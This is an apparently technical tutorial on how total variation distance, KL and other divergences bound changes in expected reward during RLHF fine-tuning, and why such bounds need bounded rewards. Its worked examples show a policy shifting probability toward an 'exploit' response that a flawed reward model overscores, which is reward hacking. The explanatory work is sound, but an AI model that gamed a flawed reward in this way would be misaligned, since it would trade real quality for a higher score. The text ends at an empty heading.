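# Total variation bounds on changes in expected reward, and why they need bounded rewards

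## What are total variation distance, the reward gap and the range of a reward?

Total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If fine-tuning shifts a language model's distribution over responses by a given total variation distance, the average reward of its responses changes by at most that distance times the range of the reward, which is the largest possible reward minus the smallest. This guarantee is useful to developers because they fine-tune models to score well on a learned, imperfect measure of quality, but it requires that measure's scores to be bounded.

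### Reward models and the reference policy

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every response it could write. Researchers who train it by reinforcement learning therefore treat it as a *policy*, written π, where π(y) is the probability of response y. (The prompt stays fixed and out of the notation unless it matters.)

The standard way to fit a policy to human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes its three usual stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good demonstrations. Second, the fine-tuned model generates pairs of responses to the same prompts, human labellers mark the response they prefer in each pair, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred response the higher score. The reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned model with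 an added layer that outputs a single number. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its responses score as high as possible.

The designers care about the quality of a response, its *true reward* r, which nobody observes directly. The labellers' choices are noisy evidence about it. The reward model's score is a proxy for r, called the *proxy reward* r̂, and the difference e = r̂ − r is the *proxy error* of that response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Its reward models predicted the preferences of labellers whose data they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of held-out labellers with 69.6%. These accuracies are reasonable, since they are close to the rate at which labellers agreed among themselves. But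 they are averages over the kind of responses the labellers compared, and reinforcement learning favours any response with a high score, including responses that no labeller saw.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes what happens when this search goes too far: nonsensical text, repeated text, sudden changes of language, too many special characters, or mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer. This is usually called over-optimisation.

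To limit it, developers keep the policy near a *reference policy* π0, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. They can impose a hard constraint, a distance from π0 that the policy may not exceed. More often they subtract a penalty and maximise

E_π[r̂(y)] − β · D(π ‖ π0),

where E_π is the average over responses drawn from π, D is some measure of drift and the coefficient β sets its price. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives the rationale: the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, and it also preserves variety in the responses. The usual D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, defined below, which according to Lambert most RLHF implementations still used as of 2026.

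This limit is easy to confuse with the one in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm. PPO restricts each update relative to the *rollout policy*, the recent copy of the model that generated the current batch of samples. Developers replace that copy as training proceeds, so many small permitted updates can add up to a large drift from π0.

### What preference data leave open

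Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of a labeller preferring response y₁ to response y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any real number into a probability. A score difference of 0.4 corresponds to a 60% preference, a difference of 2 to 88% and a difference of 5 to 99.3%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r̂(preferred) − r̂(rejected)) over the labelled pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

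This loss does not determine where zero lies. Adding 1,000 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves each difference, each predicted preference and the loss itself unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, explains that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that even with enough comparisons, the estimate converges to the real reward only up to an additive constant. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself. The InstructGPT team chose a zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

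The free constant does no harm to the quantity of interest here, the *reward gap*. This is the difference in expected reward between two policies under one and the same reward function:

E_π[r(y)] − E_π0[r(y)] for the true reward, and the same expression with r̂ for the proxy.

Adding a constant to the reward does not change the gap, because each policy's probabilities sum to 1 and both averages therefore rise by the same amount. The range does not change either, as long as it is computed separately for each prompt. If scores run from 0 to 2 on one prompt and from 100 to 102 on another, the range is 2 on each. Pooling the two prompts gives a range of 102, nearly all of which comes from the arbitrary choice of zero point for each prompt.

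The lack of a fixed range is more serious than the lack of a fixed zero, which is harmless. Suppose every labeller prefers one response of a pair to the other. The loss on that pair is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the preferred response's score minus the other's. The loss is about 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and about 0.00005 at a margin of 10, and it never reaches zero, so a wider margin always fits slightly better. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats this as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models, in which predicted preferences converge to 1, and adds a term to the training objective to restrain the growth of the margin. According to Lambert, most reward models have no regularisation beyond the basic comparison loss. An earlier version of his book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes the standard form of the model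 as having "unbounded scores".

Large differences in reward are also the hardest to estimate accurately from the data. The error bound in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* has p(1 − p) in its denominator, where p is a preference probability, so it grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. The paper recommends comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

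Any fixed reward model has a finite range on responses of limited length, because there are only finitely many such responses. But there are too many to search for the highest and lowest scores, and the loss gives no reason to expect the range to be small. Theorists who need a range therefore assume one. For example, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) assumes that the true reward lies between 0 and a known maximum, and clips the fitted score differences to match.

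### Three definitions of total variation distance

The most direct definition of total variation distance (TV) adds up how much the two policies disagree about each response and halves the total:

TV(π, π0) = ½ Σ |π(y) − π0(y)|, summed over all responses y.

The factor of one half corrects for double counting. Probabilities sum to one, so π must take from some responses whatever probability it adds to others, and the sum of absolute differences counts both the gain and the loss.

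Equivalently, TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any event. An event is a set of responses, such as all responses that contain an apology. The difference is largest for the set of responses that π makes more likely than π0 does. If TV is 0.1, no property of a response can be more than ten percentage points more or less common under π than under π0.

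The remaining definition of TV uses couplings. A *coupling* of π and π0 is a procedure that draws a pair of responses. The first response on its own follows π and the second on its own follows π0, but the two may depend on each other in any way. TV is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the two responses differ.

*Mixing Times, Strong Stationary Times, and Coupling* (Valiant and Wootters, 2025), a set of lecture notes for a Stanford course, works through a simple example with two coins, one fair and one that lands heads with probability 0.6.

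- By the sum, TV is ½ (|0.6 − 0.5| + |0.4 − 0.5|) = 0.1.
- By events, the best choice is "heads", with probability 0.6 under one coin and 0.5 under the other, a difference of 0.1.
- For the coupling, let both coins land heads with probability 0.5 and both tails with probability 0.4. In the remaining 0.1 of cases the fair coin lands tails and the biased coin heads. Each coin then has its correct probabilities, and the two disagree with probability 0.1.

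The same method works for any two distributions. The overlap is the sum, over all responses, of the smaller of the probabilities that π and π0 give each response, and it equals 1 − TV. With probability 1 − TV, we draw one response in proportion to these smaller probabilities and use it for both samples. Otherwise, we draw the first sample from the responses that π makes more likely and the second from those that π0 makes more likely, each in proportion to the excess. No coupling can make the samples agree more often, because the probability that both equal a given response is at most the smaller of its two probabilities.

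### f-divergences

TV belongs to a large family of measures that are all built from the *density ratio* t(y) = π(y) / π0(y), the factor by which the new policy has made a response more or less likely. Choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and average it under the reference policy:

D_f(π ‖ π0) = Σ π0(y) · f(π(y) / π0(y)).

This is an *f-divergence*. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form, which has an extra term for responses that are impossible under π0. An ordinary language model gives every response nonzero probability, so that term is zero. The table gives f for five f-divergences, along with the value of each divergence for the biased coin measured against the fair one. Logarithms are natural.

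| Divergence | f(t) | Largest possible value | Value for the coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | half the absolute value of t − 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| KL | t log t | none | 0.020 |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | none | 0.04 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ [t log(2t/(t+1)) + log(2/(t+1))] | log 2, about 0.69 | 0.005 |
| Squared Hellinger | ½ (√t − 1)² | 1 | 0.005 |

Conventions differ a little: Go and colleagues leave out the ½ in the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so their values are twice those shown.

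The third column follows from the shape of f. Let s be the slope that f approaches as t grows. Since f is convex, f(t) is never more than f(0) + s·t. The average of t under π0 is 1, so the divergence is never more than f(0) + s. For TV both terms are ½, so the maximum is 1. The slope is log t + 1 for KL and 2(t − 1) for chi-squared. Both slopes grow without limit, so these divergences have no finite maximum. A *bounded divergence* is one with a finite maximum, such as TV, Jensen–Shannon or squared Hellinger.

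### A model with three responses

The example used throughout is a model that can give only three responses to a certain prompt. "Ordinary" is acceptable and by far the most common, while "Good" is better but less common. "Exploit" is worthless, but a flaw in the reward model gives it the top score. In practice, it might be a string of special characters. The reference policy produces "Exploit" once in a thousand samples.

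| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy reward, raw | Proxy reward, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.899 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 0 | 50 | 1 |

The proxy reward of "exploit", written h, is set for illustration to 50 when the reward model's scores are raw and 1 when they are bounded. The proxy is exactly right on the other two responses, so its only error is on one rare response, which is a generous assumption about the reward model. The true reward has a range of 0.9. The proxy's range is 49.5 with raw scores and 0.5 with bounded ones.

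The reference policy's expected true reward is 0.899 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.5395. Its expected proxy reward is 0.5895 with raw scores and 0.5405 with bounded ones, so the flaw is hardly visible in the averages before training begins.

Suppose training moves 0.1 of probability from "ordinary" to "exploit". The new probabilities are 0.799, 0.1 and 0.101. TV from the reference policy is 0.1, the same as between the two coins, although the density ratio of "exploit" is 101. Expected true reward falls to 0.4895, a reward gap of −0.05. The gap under the proxy is +0.05 with bounded scores and +4.95 with raw scores.

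## Why does a limit on total variation cap the change in expected reward?

In the three-response example, moving 0.1 of probability from "ordinary" to "exploit" raised the average proxy reward by 0.1 times the range of the scores, whether these were bounded or raw. This is an instance of a general inequality. For any two policies and any reward function with a finite range,

|E_π[r(y)] − E_π0[r(y)]| ≤ range(r) × TV(π, π0).

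Here r can be the true reward, the proxy reward or any other number attached to each response.

### The proof

The reward gap is a single sum over responses:

E_π[r(y)] − E_π0[r(y)] = Σ (π(y) − π0(y)) · r(y).

Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the gap in expected reward unchanged, so we can replace r(y) with r(y) − c, where c is the lowest reward. The shifted reward then lies between 0 and R, the difference between the highest and lowest rewards.

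*Split the responses.* Let G be the set of responses that π makes more likely than π0 does, and let L be all the others. The probability that G gains equals the probability that L loses, and both amounts equal TV. The gap becomes

Σ over G of (π(y) − π0(y)) · (r(y) − c) − Σ over L of (π0(y) − π(y)) · (r(y) − c).

Each term in the sum over G is a number between 0 and R times a weight, and the weights add up to TV, so the sum lies between 0 and R × TV. The same is true of the sum over L. The two sums therefore differ by at most R × TV, which proves the bound in both directions.

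The same steps work for continuous distributions, as Charalambous, Tzortzis and colleagues (2013) show in *Extremum Problems with Total Variation Distance and their Applications*.

A shorter proof uses a coupling to draw a pair of responses, one from each distribution, that agree as often as possible. The two responses then differ with probability TV. Their rewards are equal when the responses agree and at most R apart when they differ, so the average difference in reward is at most R × TV.

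Developers train on many prompts, and the bound holds for each one. Averaging these bounds shows that the overall gap in expected reward is at most the largest reward range on any single prompt times the average TV.

### Two common forms of the bound

Many papers on language-model training state the bound with the largest absolute reward instead of the range:

|E_π[r(y)] − E_π0[r(y)]| ≤ 2 × max|r| × TV(π, π0).

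*COBALT* (2026), a paper on training models to write code over several turns, derives this in one line. It replaces every reward in the sum with the largest absolute reward and adds up |π(y) − π0(y)|, which gives 2 × TV. This is shorter than the proof above, but it skips the subtraction of a constant, so the bound changes if every reward is shifted by the same amount.

Centring the reward removes this dependence. If we subtract the midpoint between the highest and lowest rewards, the largest absolute value becomes half the range, so the bound is 2 × ½ × range × TV, which equals the range form. Charalambous and colleagues state the general fact that the range is twice the smallest maximum absolute value that any constant shift can achieve.

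For a reward between −1 and 1, the two forms give the same bound. For a reward between 0 and 1, the range form's bound is half as large as the absolute form's. The absolute form's bound is never more than twice the range form's when zero lies between the lowest and highest rewards, but it can be otherwise. In the three-response example, the bounded proxy scores run from 0.5 to 1, so the absolute form gives 2 × TV and the range form gives 0.5 × TV, a quarter as much. If a reward model scored every response to a prompt between 100 and 102, the absolute form would give 204 × TV and the range form would give 2 × TV.

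*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the reward has absolute value at most ξ, and the error terms in its guarantees are proportional to ξ. A verifier that awards 0 or 1 has ξ = 1. Changing the awards to −½ and ½ leaves differences in reward unchanged but halves both ξ and the error terms.

### With or without the factor of one half

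Another factor of two comes from the definition of TV itself. Some authors leave out the ½ and use the plain sum of absolute differences, which can reach 2. Charalambous and colleagues do so, as do Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*. Each result then has two versions. (The last row is Pinsker's inequality, derived below.)

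| | TV with the ½ | TV without the ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value | 1 | 2 |
| Cap on the reward gap, range form | range × TV | range × TV / 2 |
| Cap on the reward gap, absolute form | 2 × max abs. reward × TV | max abs. reward × TV |
| Upper limit on TV from KL | √(KL / 2) | √(2 × KL) |

Using a TV value from one column in a formula from the other can produce a false guarantee. For example, if a developer measures TV with the ½, gets 0.05, andEnters it into range × TV / 2 with a range of 0.5, the result is a cap of 0.0125, but the policy described in the next part gains 0.025. The opposite mistake, using a value measured without the ½ in range × TV, gives a valid cap that is twice as large as necessary. A training limit of "TV at most 0.1" is ambiguous in the same way, because it lets the policy move 0.1 of probability if TV is defined with the ½ and 0.05 if it is defined without it.

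*Beyond Imitation* (2025) mixes the two conventions in one proof. It writes the sum of absolute differences as twice the TV, which is right if TV includes the ½, and then justifies the next step by saying that total variation is at most 2, which is right only if it does not. The final result still holds because the sum of absolute differences is at most 2. The easiest way to identify a paper's convention is to check what value it gives two distributions with no overlap.

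### The best policy under a hard limit

Some policies reach the cap exactly, so nobody can tighten the inequality without further assumptions. Suppose a developer imposes a hard limit TV ≤ δ and the optimiser finds the policy with the highest expected reward within it. Moving probability from one response to another changes expected reward by the amount moved times the difference between their rewards. The optimiser therefore gains most by moving δ of probability from the lowest-scoring responses to the highest-scoring one. If the lowest-scoring responses hold at least δ between them, the gain is exactly range × δ.

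With bounded scores (h = 1) and δ = 0.05, the proxy's scores range from 0.5 for "ordinary" to 1 for "exploit".

| Response | Reference probability | Best policy under the limit | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.899 | 0.849 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 0.051 | 1 | 0 |

Expected proxy reward rises from 0.5405 to 0.5655, a gain of 0.025, which equals the cap of 0.5 × 0.05. Expected true reward falls from 0.5395 to 0.5145, a loss of 0.025 against a cap of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The cap on the true reward limits the size of the change but not its direction.

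To lose the full 0.045, the policy would have to take the probability from "good" instead of "ordinary". That would raise the proxy by only 0.005, so optimising this proxy does not favour it. The loss is below its cap here because the proxy happens to rank "ordinary" lowest.

How rare a response was also doesn't affect whether the best policy makes it more likely. The probability of "Exploit" rises from 0.001 to 0.051, a 51-fold increase, but this uses no more of the TV limit than adding 0.05 to the probability of a common response.

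When the lowest-scoring responses hold less than δ, the policy empties them and continues with the next lowest. Charalambous and colleagues prove that this procedure is optimal for any finite set of responses. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of methods for planning against an uncertain probability distribution, gives the resulting maximum as a formula:

highest expected reward = δ × (top reward) + (1 − δ) × (average reward of the best 1 − δ of π0).

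The "best 1 − δ of π0" is what remains after removing the lowest-scoring δ of probability. Suppose an optimiser uses the true reward in the example, again with δ = 0.05. The lowest-scoring response is now "exploit", which has a probability of only 0.001. The optimiser moves that 0.001, and another 0.049 from "ordinary", to "good". The gain is 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.049 × 0.4 = 0.0205, less than half the cap of 0.045. The range form therefore overestimates the possible gain when very bad responses are already rare. The formula corrects for this, but it requires the distribution of rewards under π0 and not just the two extremes.

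The policy takes probability from the worst responses first, so each equal increase in δ raises expected reward by no more than the one before. Under the bounded proxy, each unit of probability taken from "ordinary" adds 0.5. Once "ordinary" has no probability left, at δ = 0.899, each unit taken from "good" adds 0.1. At δ = 0.999 the policy produces only "exploit", so raising δ further has no effect.

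Conversely, if the average proxy score has risen by g, TV is at least g divided by the range. If the average score on the bounded proxy, which has a range of 0.5, rises by 0.025, a developer can tell without computing TV that at least 0.05 of probability has moved.

### Why no smaller distance gives the same guarantee

Suppose someone proposes another measure of drift, d(π, π0), and claims that the reward gap never exceeds range × d for any reward. We can test the claim with a reward that pays 1 for each response in G, the set that π made more likely, and 0 for every other response. Its range is 1 and its gap is the total probability that G gained, which is TV. So d must be at least TV. Together with the proof above, this gives another definition of total variation:

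TV(π, π0) = the largest reward gap between π and π0 over all rewards of range 1.

Statisticians call a distance of this form an *integral probability metric*, which is the largest difference in expectation between two distributions over a chosen class of functions (*Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics*, 2020). Different classes give different distances. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that total variation is essentially the only f-divergence that is also an integral probability metric. KL, chi-squared, Jensen–Shannon and squared Hellinger can limit the gap in expected reward, but none of them equals the largest gap over a class of rewards.

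The exception in the theorem is a trivial distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are equal and infinite otherwise. It arises when the class contains all real-valued functions, so if rewards are unbounded, no finite distance can cap the difference in expected reward for all of them.

For a given reward, the TV bound can considerably overstate the change in expected reward. A policy that rewrites every answer in a different tone may have a TV near 1 from the reference policy, yet its expected reward stays the same if the reward depends only on the final number. We can then apply the bound to the distribution of final answers instead of full responses, which never loosens it because grouping responses together never increases TV. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) uses this approach for rewards that depend only on the extracted answer, and notes that it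 fails if the reward also depends on the reasoning before the answer.

### From KL to total variation

Most RLHF implementations measure drift by KL rather than TV, so the bound is more useful with KL on the right-hand side. Pinsker's inequality provides the conversion:

TV(π, π0) ≤ √(KL(π ‖ π0) / 2).

*A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) proves that KL divergence is at least 2 × TV² by first treating distributions with only two outcomes. Let the first outcome have probability p under one distribution and q under the other, with p larger than q. The KL divergence between them equals the integral of (p − x) / (x(1 − x)) as x runs from q to p. Since x(1 − x) is never more than ¼, the integral is at least that of 4(p − x), which is 2(p − q)². The TV between the two distributions is p − q, so this lower bound equals 2 × TV².

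For a language model, group all responses into G and L. Grouping leaves TV unchanged, because G gains the same total probability as before, and it cannot increase KL. So KL between the full policies is also at least 2 × TV², which rearranges to Pinsker's inequality. Combined with the main bound,

|E_π[r(y)] − E_π0[r(y)]| ≤ range(r) × √(KL(π ‖ π0) / 2).

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses this version to limit how much further a proxy can drift from the true reward during optimisation. The paper treats the prompt and the response as a single draw, so the KL in the bound is averaged over prompts.

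Because of the square root in Pinsker's inequality, a developer who wants a cap ten times smaller must make KL a hundred times smaller. The inequality's bound can also be close to the true TV or far above it. For the two coins of the previous section, KL is about 0.0201 and the inequality gives 0.1003, almost equal to the true TV of 0.1. For the policy that moves 0.05 of probability to "exploit", KL is about 0.152 and the inequality gives 0.276, more than five times the true TV. KL is large in that case because, unlike TV, it depends on the density ratio, which is 51. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe the same pattern in next-token distributions, where Pinsker's inequality is loose when the change is concentrated on a few tokens. They therefore keep bounds based on TV alongside those based on KL.

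TV is symmetric and KL is not, so exchanging the two policies in Pinsker's inequality gives a second bound on TV. In the same example, KL(π0 ‖ π) is about 0.048, which gives a bound of 0.154. This is still three times too high, but it is tighter than the first bound.

When KL exceeds 2, Pinsker's inequality allows TV to exceed 1, which is impossible anyway, so the bound is vacuous. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality avoids this:

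TV(π, π0) ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL(π ‖ π0))).

Its proof uses two sums over responses. Summing the smaller of the two policies' probabilities for each response gives their overlap, 1 − TV, and summing the larger gives 1 + TV. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of these sums, 1 − TV², is at least the square of Σ √(π(y) · π0(y)). That last sum is the average of √(π0(y) / π(y)) over responses drawn from π, so by Jensen's inequality it is at least e^(−KL/2). Squaring this bound gives the result, 1 − TV² ≥ e^(−KL).

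The table shows the cap that each inequality places on the reward gap when the reward has a range of 1.

| KL | Cap by Pinsker | Cap by Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.627 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.795 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.930 |
| 5 | 1.58 (vacuous) | 0.997 |
| 10 | 2.24 (vacuous) | 0.99998 |

*On f-Divergences* (2018) reports that Pinsker's inequality gives the lower cap on TV when the KL is below about 1.594, and Bretagnolle–Huber gives the lower cap above that. Canonne shows that the Bretagnolle–Huber cap is never more than √2 times Pinsker's. He also cites a sharper inequality by Vajda, which lowers the cap at a KL of 2 from 0.930 to about 0.900 but has no simple formula for TV in terms of KL.

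Statisticians value the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality because it proves that two distributions with finite KL always overlap. Canonne uses it to show how many tosses are needed to tell a biased coin from a fair one with high confidence. But when KL is large, the inequality barely limits the change in expected reward. At a KL of 10, it rules out only changes larger than 99.998% of the reward range, and a 500-token response reaches that KL with an average of 0.02 per token.

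## What happens when the reward is unbounded, and can another assumption take its place?

Take the reference policy and, with probability δ, replace its response with one fixed response y*:

π = (1 − δ) · π0 + δ · (always y*).

At most a fraction δ of the samples change, so TV(π, π0) is at most δ. The reward gap is

E_π[r(y)] − E_π0[r(y)] = δ × (r(y*) − E_π0[r(y)]).

If the reward has no upper limit, then for any δ > 0 and any target M, some response has a reward above E_π0[r(y)] + M/δ. Mixing that response into π0 with weight δ raises expected reward by more than M. A finite reward range is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a TV guarantee.

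In the three-response example, let y* be "exploit", h its proxy score, and δ 0.05. The average proxy score rises by about 2.5 if h is 50, by about 50 if h is 1,000, and by about 50,000 if h is a million. In all three cases, TV is just under 0.05 and expected true reward falls by 0.027.

If a reward has an upper bound but no lower bound, its expected value can rise only by a limited amount within a TV limit, but it can fall by any amount. The reverse holds for a reward with only a lower bound. Training pushes the proxy reward up, so the lack of an upper bound is the problem there.

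### Is any real reward model unbounded?

Any fixed reward model has a finite range on responses of limited length, so the bound holds. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) concede this in a footnote to *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a distribution of scores heavy-tailed for practical purposes if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't help a developer much. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, points out that the final linear layer of most reward models doesn't bound the score. A developer can still calculate a bound from the weights. Suppose the network normalises the vector that enters the last layer, so that its 4,096 components have a root mean square of 1. The vector then has length 64. If the layer's weight vector has length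 1 and there is no added constant, every score lies between −64 and 64. With a TV limit of 0.05, the average score can change by at most 128 × 0.05 = 6.4. If the scores of ordinary responses have a standard deviation of 2, that is more than three standard deviations, far more than a developer would want to allow.

Searching for the true maximum doesn't solve this either. Kwa and colleagues put the number of possible token sequences in their experiment at more than 10^2000, which is too many to check them all. The gap between the highest and lowest scores a partial search finds is only a lower bound on the range, and the guarantee requires an upper bound.

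### The cost of a rare response

TV allows the jump in the counterexample because it does not depend on how rare y* was under the reference policy. KL and chi-squared both increase as y* becomes rarer. The table shows what happens when a policy moves 0.05 of probability from "ordinary" to a response with the reference probability in the first column.

| Reference probability | Density ratio | TV | KL | Chi-squared |
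|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.028 |
| 0.001 | 51 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 2.5 |
| One in a million | about 50,000 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 2,500 |
| One in a billion | about 50 million | 0.05 | 0.84 | 2.5 million |

If a policy moves probability m to a response whose reference probability p is much smaller than m, chi-squared is about m²/p and KL is about m × log(m/p) − m. Making the response a million times rarer multiplies chi-squared by about a million and KL by less than six.

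These formulas also show what each distance requires of the reward. Suppose the policy spends a whole budget B on one response with score h. Under TV it can move B, so it gains about B × h. Under chi-squared it can move about √(B × p), and under KL roughly B / log(1/p). For the gain to stay limited whichever response the policy picks, high scores have to be rare enough to make up for their size:

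- under TV, h must have a fixed limit;
- under KL, h may grow in proportion to log(1/p);
- under chi-squared, h may grow in proportion to 1/√p.

If a response's reference probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion, the permitted score stays the same under TV, triples under KL and grows a thousandfold under chi-squared.

### Other pairs of assumption and distance

Each of these requirements leads to a theorem. Write μ for the expected reward under the reference policy and t(y) for the density ratio. The density ratio averages 1 under π0, so

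E_π[r(y)] − μ = E_π0[(t(y) − 1) × (r(y) − μ)].

*Chi-squared with a finite variance.* By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The root mean square of t − 1 under π0 is √chi-squared, and that of r − μ is the standard deviation of the reward under π0. Hence

|reward gap| ≤ standard deviation × √chi-squared.

If the reward is unbounded, a developer can estimate its standard deviation under the reference policy from samples drawn before training, but the estimate will be too small if the samples contain no extreme scores.

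*KL with a sub-Gaussian reward.* A reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under π0 if, for every real number λ,

log E_π0[e^(λ(r(y) − μ))] ≤ λ²σ² / 2.

A normal distribution with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality, so the condition means that the tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The proof starts from an inequality that holds for any function g with a finite average of e^g under π0:

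E_π[g(y)] ≤ KL(π ‖ π0) + log E_π0[e^g(y)].

To see why, let π* be the policy proportional to π0 × e^g. Expanding KL(π ‖ π*) gives the right-hand side minus the left, and KL is never negative. Now set g = λ(r − μ) with λ positive and divide by λ. The gap is at most KL/λ + λσ²/2, which is smallest at λ = √(2 × KL)/σ, and therefore

|reward gap| ≤ σ × √(2 × KL).

A negative λ gives the other direction. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove a version for normally distributed rewards this way in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, and Mroueh states the result for sub-Gaussian rewards. By Hoeffding's lemma, any reward with a finite range is sub-Gaussian with σ equal to half the range. Substituting this σ gives range × √(KL / 2), the same cap that followed from Pinsker's inequality, so the sub-Gaussian theorem includes the bounded case.

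The sub-Gaussian cap can also be much tighter than the caps based on TV when σ is a small part of the reward's range. At a KL of 8, the TV caps allow the average reward to move across practically the whole range, while the sub-Gaussian cap limits the move to 4σ. Mroueh adds that the tails of the reward under the reference policy determine how fast the cap grows with KL, so a better training algorithm cannot beat the √KL rate unless those tails are heavier than a normal distribution's.

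The parameter σ is not the standard deviation, though, and treating it as one can produce a false guarantee. The raw proxy scores in the three-response example have a standard deviation of 1.57 under π0. Moving 0.05 of probability from "ordinary" to "exploit" gives a KL of 0.152 and raises the average score by 2.475. Using 1.57 as σ would cap the increase at only 0.87. The smallest valid σ is about 13.3, because the condition has to cover the one response in a thousand that scores 50.

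*A capped density ratio with a reward floor.* Suppose no response becomes more than C times as likely as before. If the reward is never negative, then E_π[r] = E_π0[t × r] ≤ C × μ. If the lowest reward is c instead of 0, applying this to r − c gives

gain ≤ (C − 1) × (μ − c).

The reward only needs a finite mean. With C = 2, the probability of "exploit" can rise from 0.001 to at most 0.002, and the raw proxy can gain at most 0.0895. The best policy reaches this maximum by doubling the probabilities of both "good" and "exploit". Expected true reward then rises by 0.0395, because nearly all the shifted probability goes to "good".

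Best-of-n sampling, a common procedure, imposes such a cap without any training. A developer draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. A response can be selected only if it is among the n draws, so its probability is at most n times its probability under the reference policy. Mroueh derives upper limits on the other distances for this procedure, which for n = 16 are 0.78 for TV, 1.84 for KL and 7.3 for chi-squared. Even with a TV of 0.78, which would normally look alarming, a non-negative reward with a mean of 1 under the reference policy cannot average more than 16 after best-of-16 selection, however high its top score.

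*Rényi divergences* connect these results. The Rényi divergence of order α is the logarithm of the average of t^α under π0, divided by α − 1. It approaches KL as α approaches 1, equals log(1 + chi-squared) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α grows without limit (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*). Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, shows that a finite divergence of order α caps the gap if the reward has a finite moment of order α / (α − 1). This is the second moment at α = 2 and little more than the mean for very large α. As α approaches 1, the order of the required moment grows without limit, which is why a cap based on KL needs the reward to have such light tails.

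*TV with second moments under both policies.* It is tempting to keep TV and ask only for finite second moments. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the sum of |π(y) − π0(y)| × |r(y)| gives

|reward gap| ≤ √(2 × TV) × √(E_π[r²] + E_π0[r²]).

The inequality is true, but the assumption about π already contains most of what we wanted to prove. Expected reward under π is at most √E_π[r²], so if this second moment is small, expected reward must be small too. In the counterexample, the second moment under π is at least δ × h², and it grows without limit along with the gap. A developer could estimate the second moment by sampling from the trained policy, but could use the same samples to estimate expected reward directly. An assumption is useful here only if it concerns the reference policy, which training doesn't change.

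The table lists these results. Its last column shows each cap for the policy that moves 0.05 of probability to "exploit" under the raw proxy, where the actual gain is 2.475.

| Limit on | Assumption about the reward | Cap on the gap | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | finite range | range × TV | 2.475 |
| KL | sub-Gaussian under π0 | σ × √(2 × KL) | 7.3 |
| Chi-squared | finite variance under π0 | standard deviation × √chi-squared | 2.480 |
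| Density ratio, at most C | floor c, finite mean under π0 | (C − 1) × (μ − c), for gains | 4.475 |
| TV | finite second moments under both | √(2 × TV) × √(sum of second moments) | 3.6 |

The TV cap is the tightest here, since this policy was built to reach it. Suppose instead that the flaw is rarer and more extreme, with a reference probability of one in a billion and a score of 50,000. The standard deviation hardly changes (1.59 instead of 1.57), so a chi-squared limit of 0.01 still caps the gain at about 0.16, but a TV limit of 0.05 now allows a gain of 2,500.

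### KL and heavy-tailed scores

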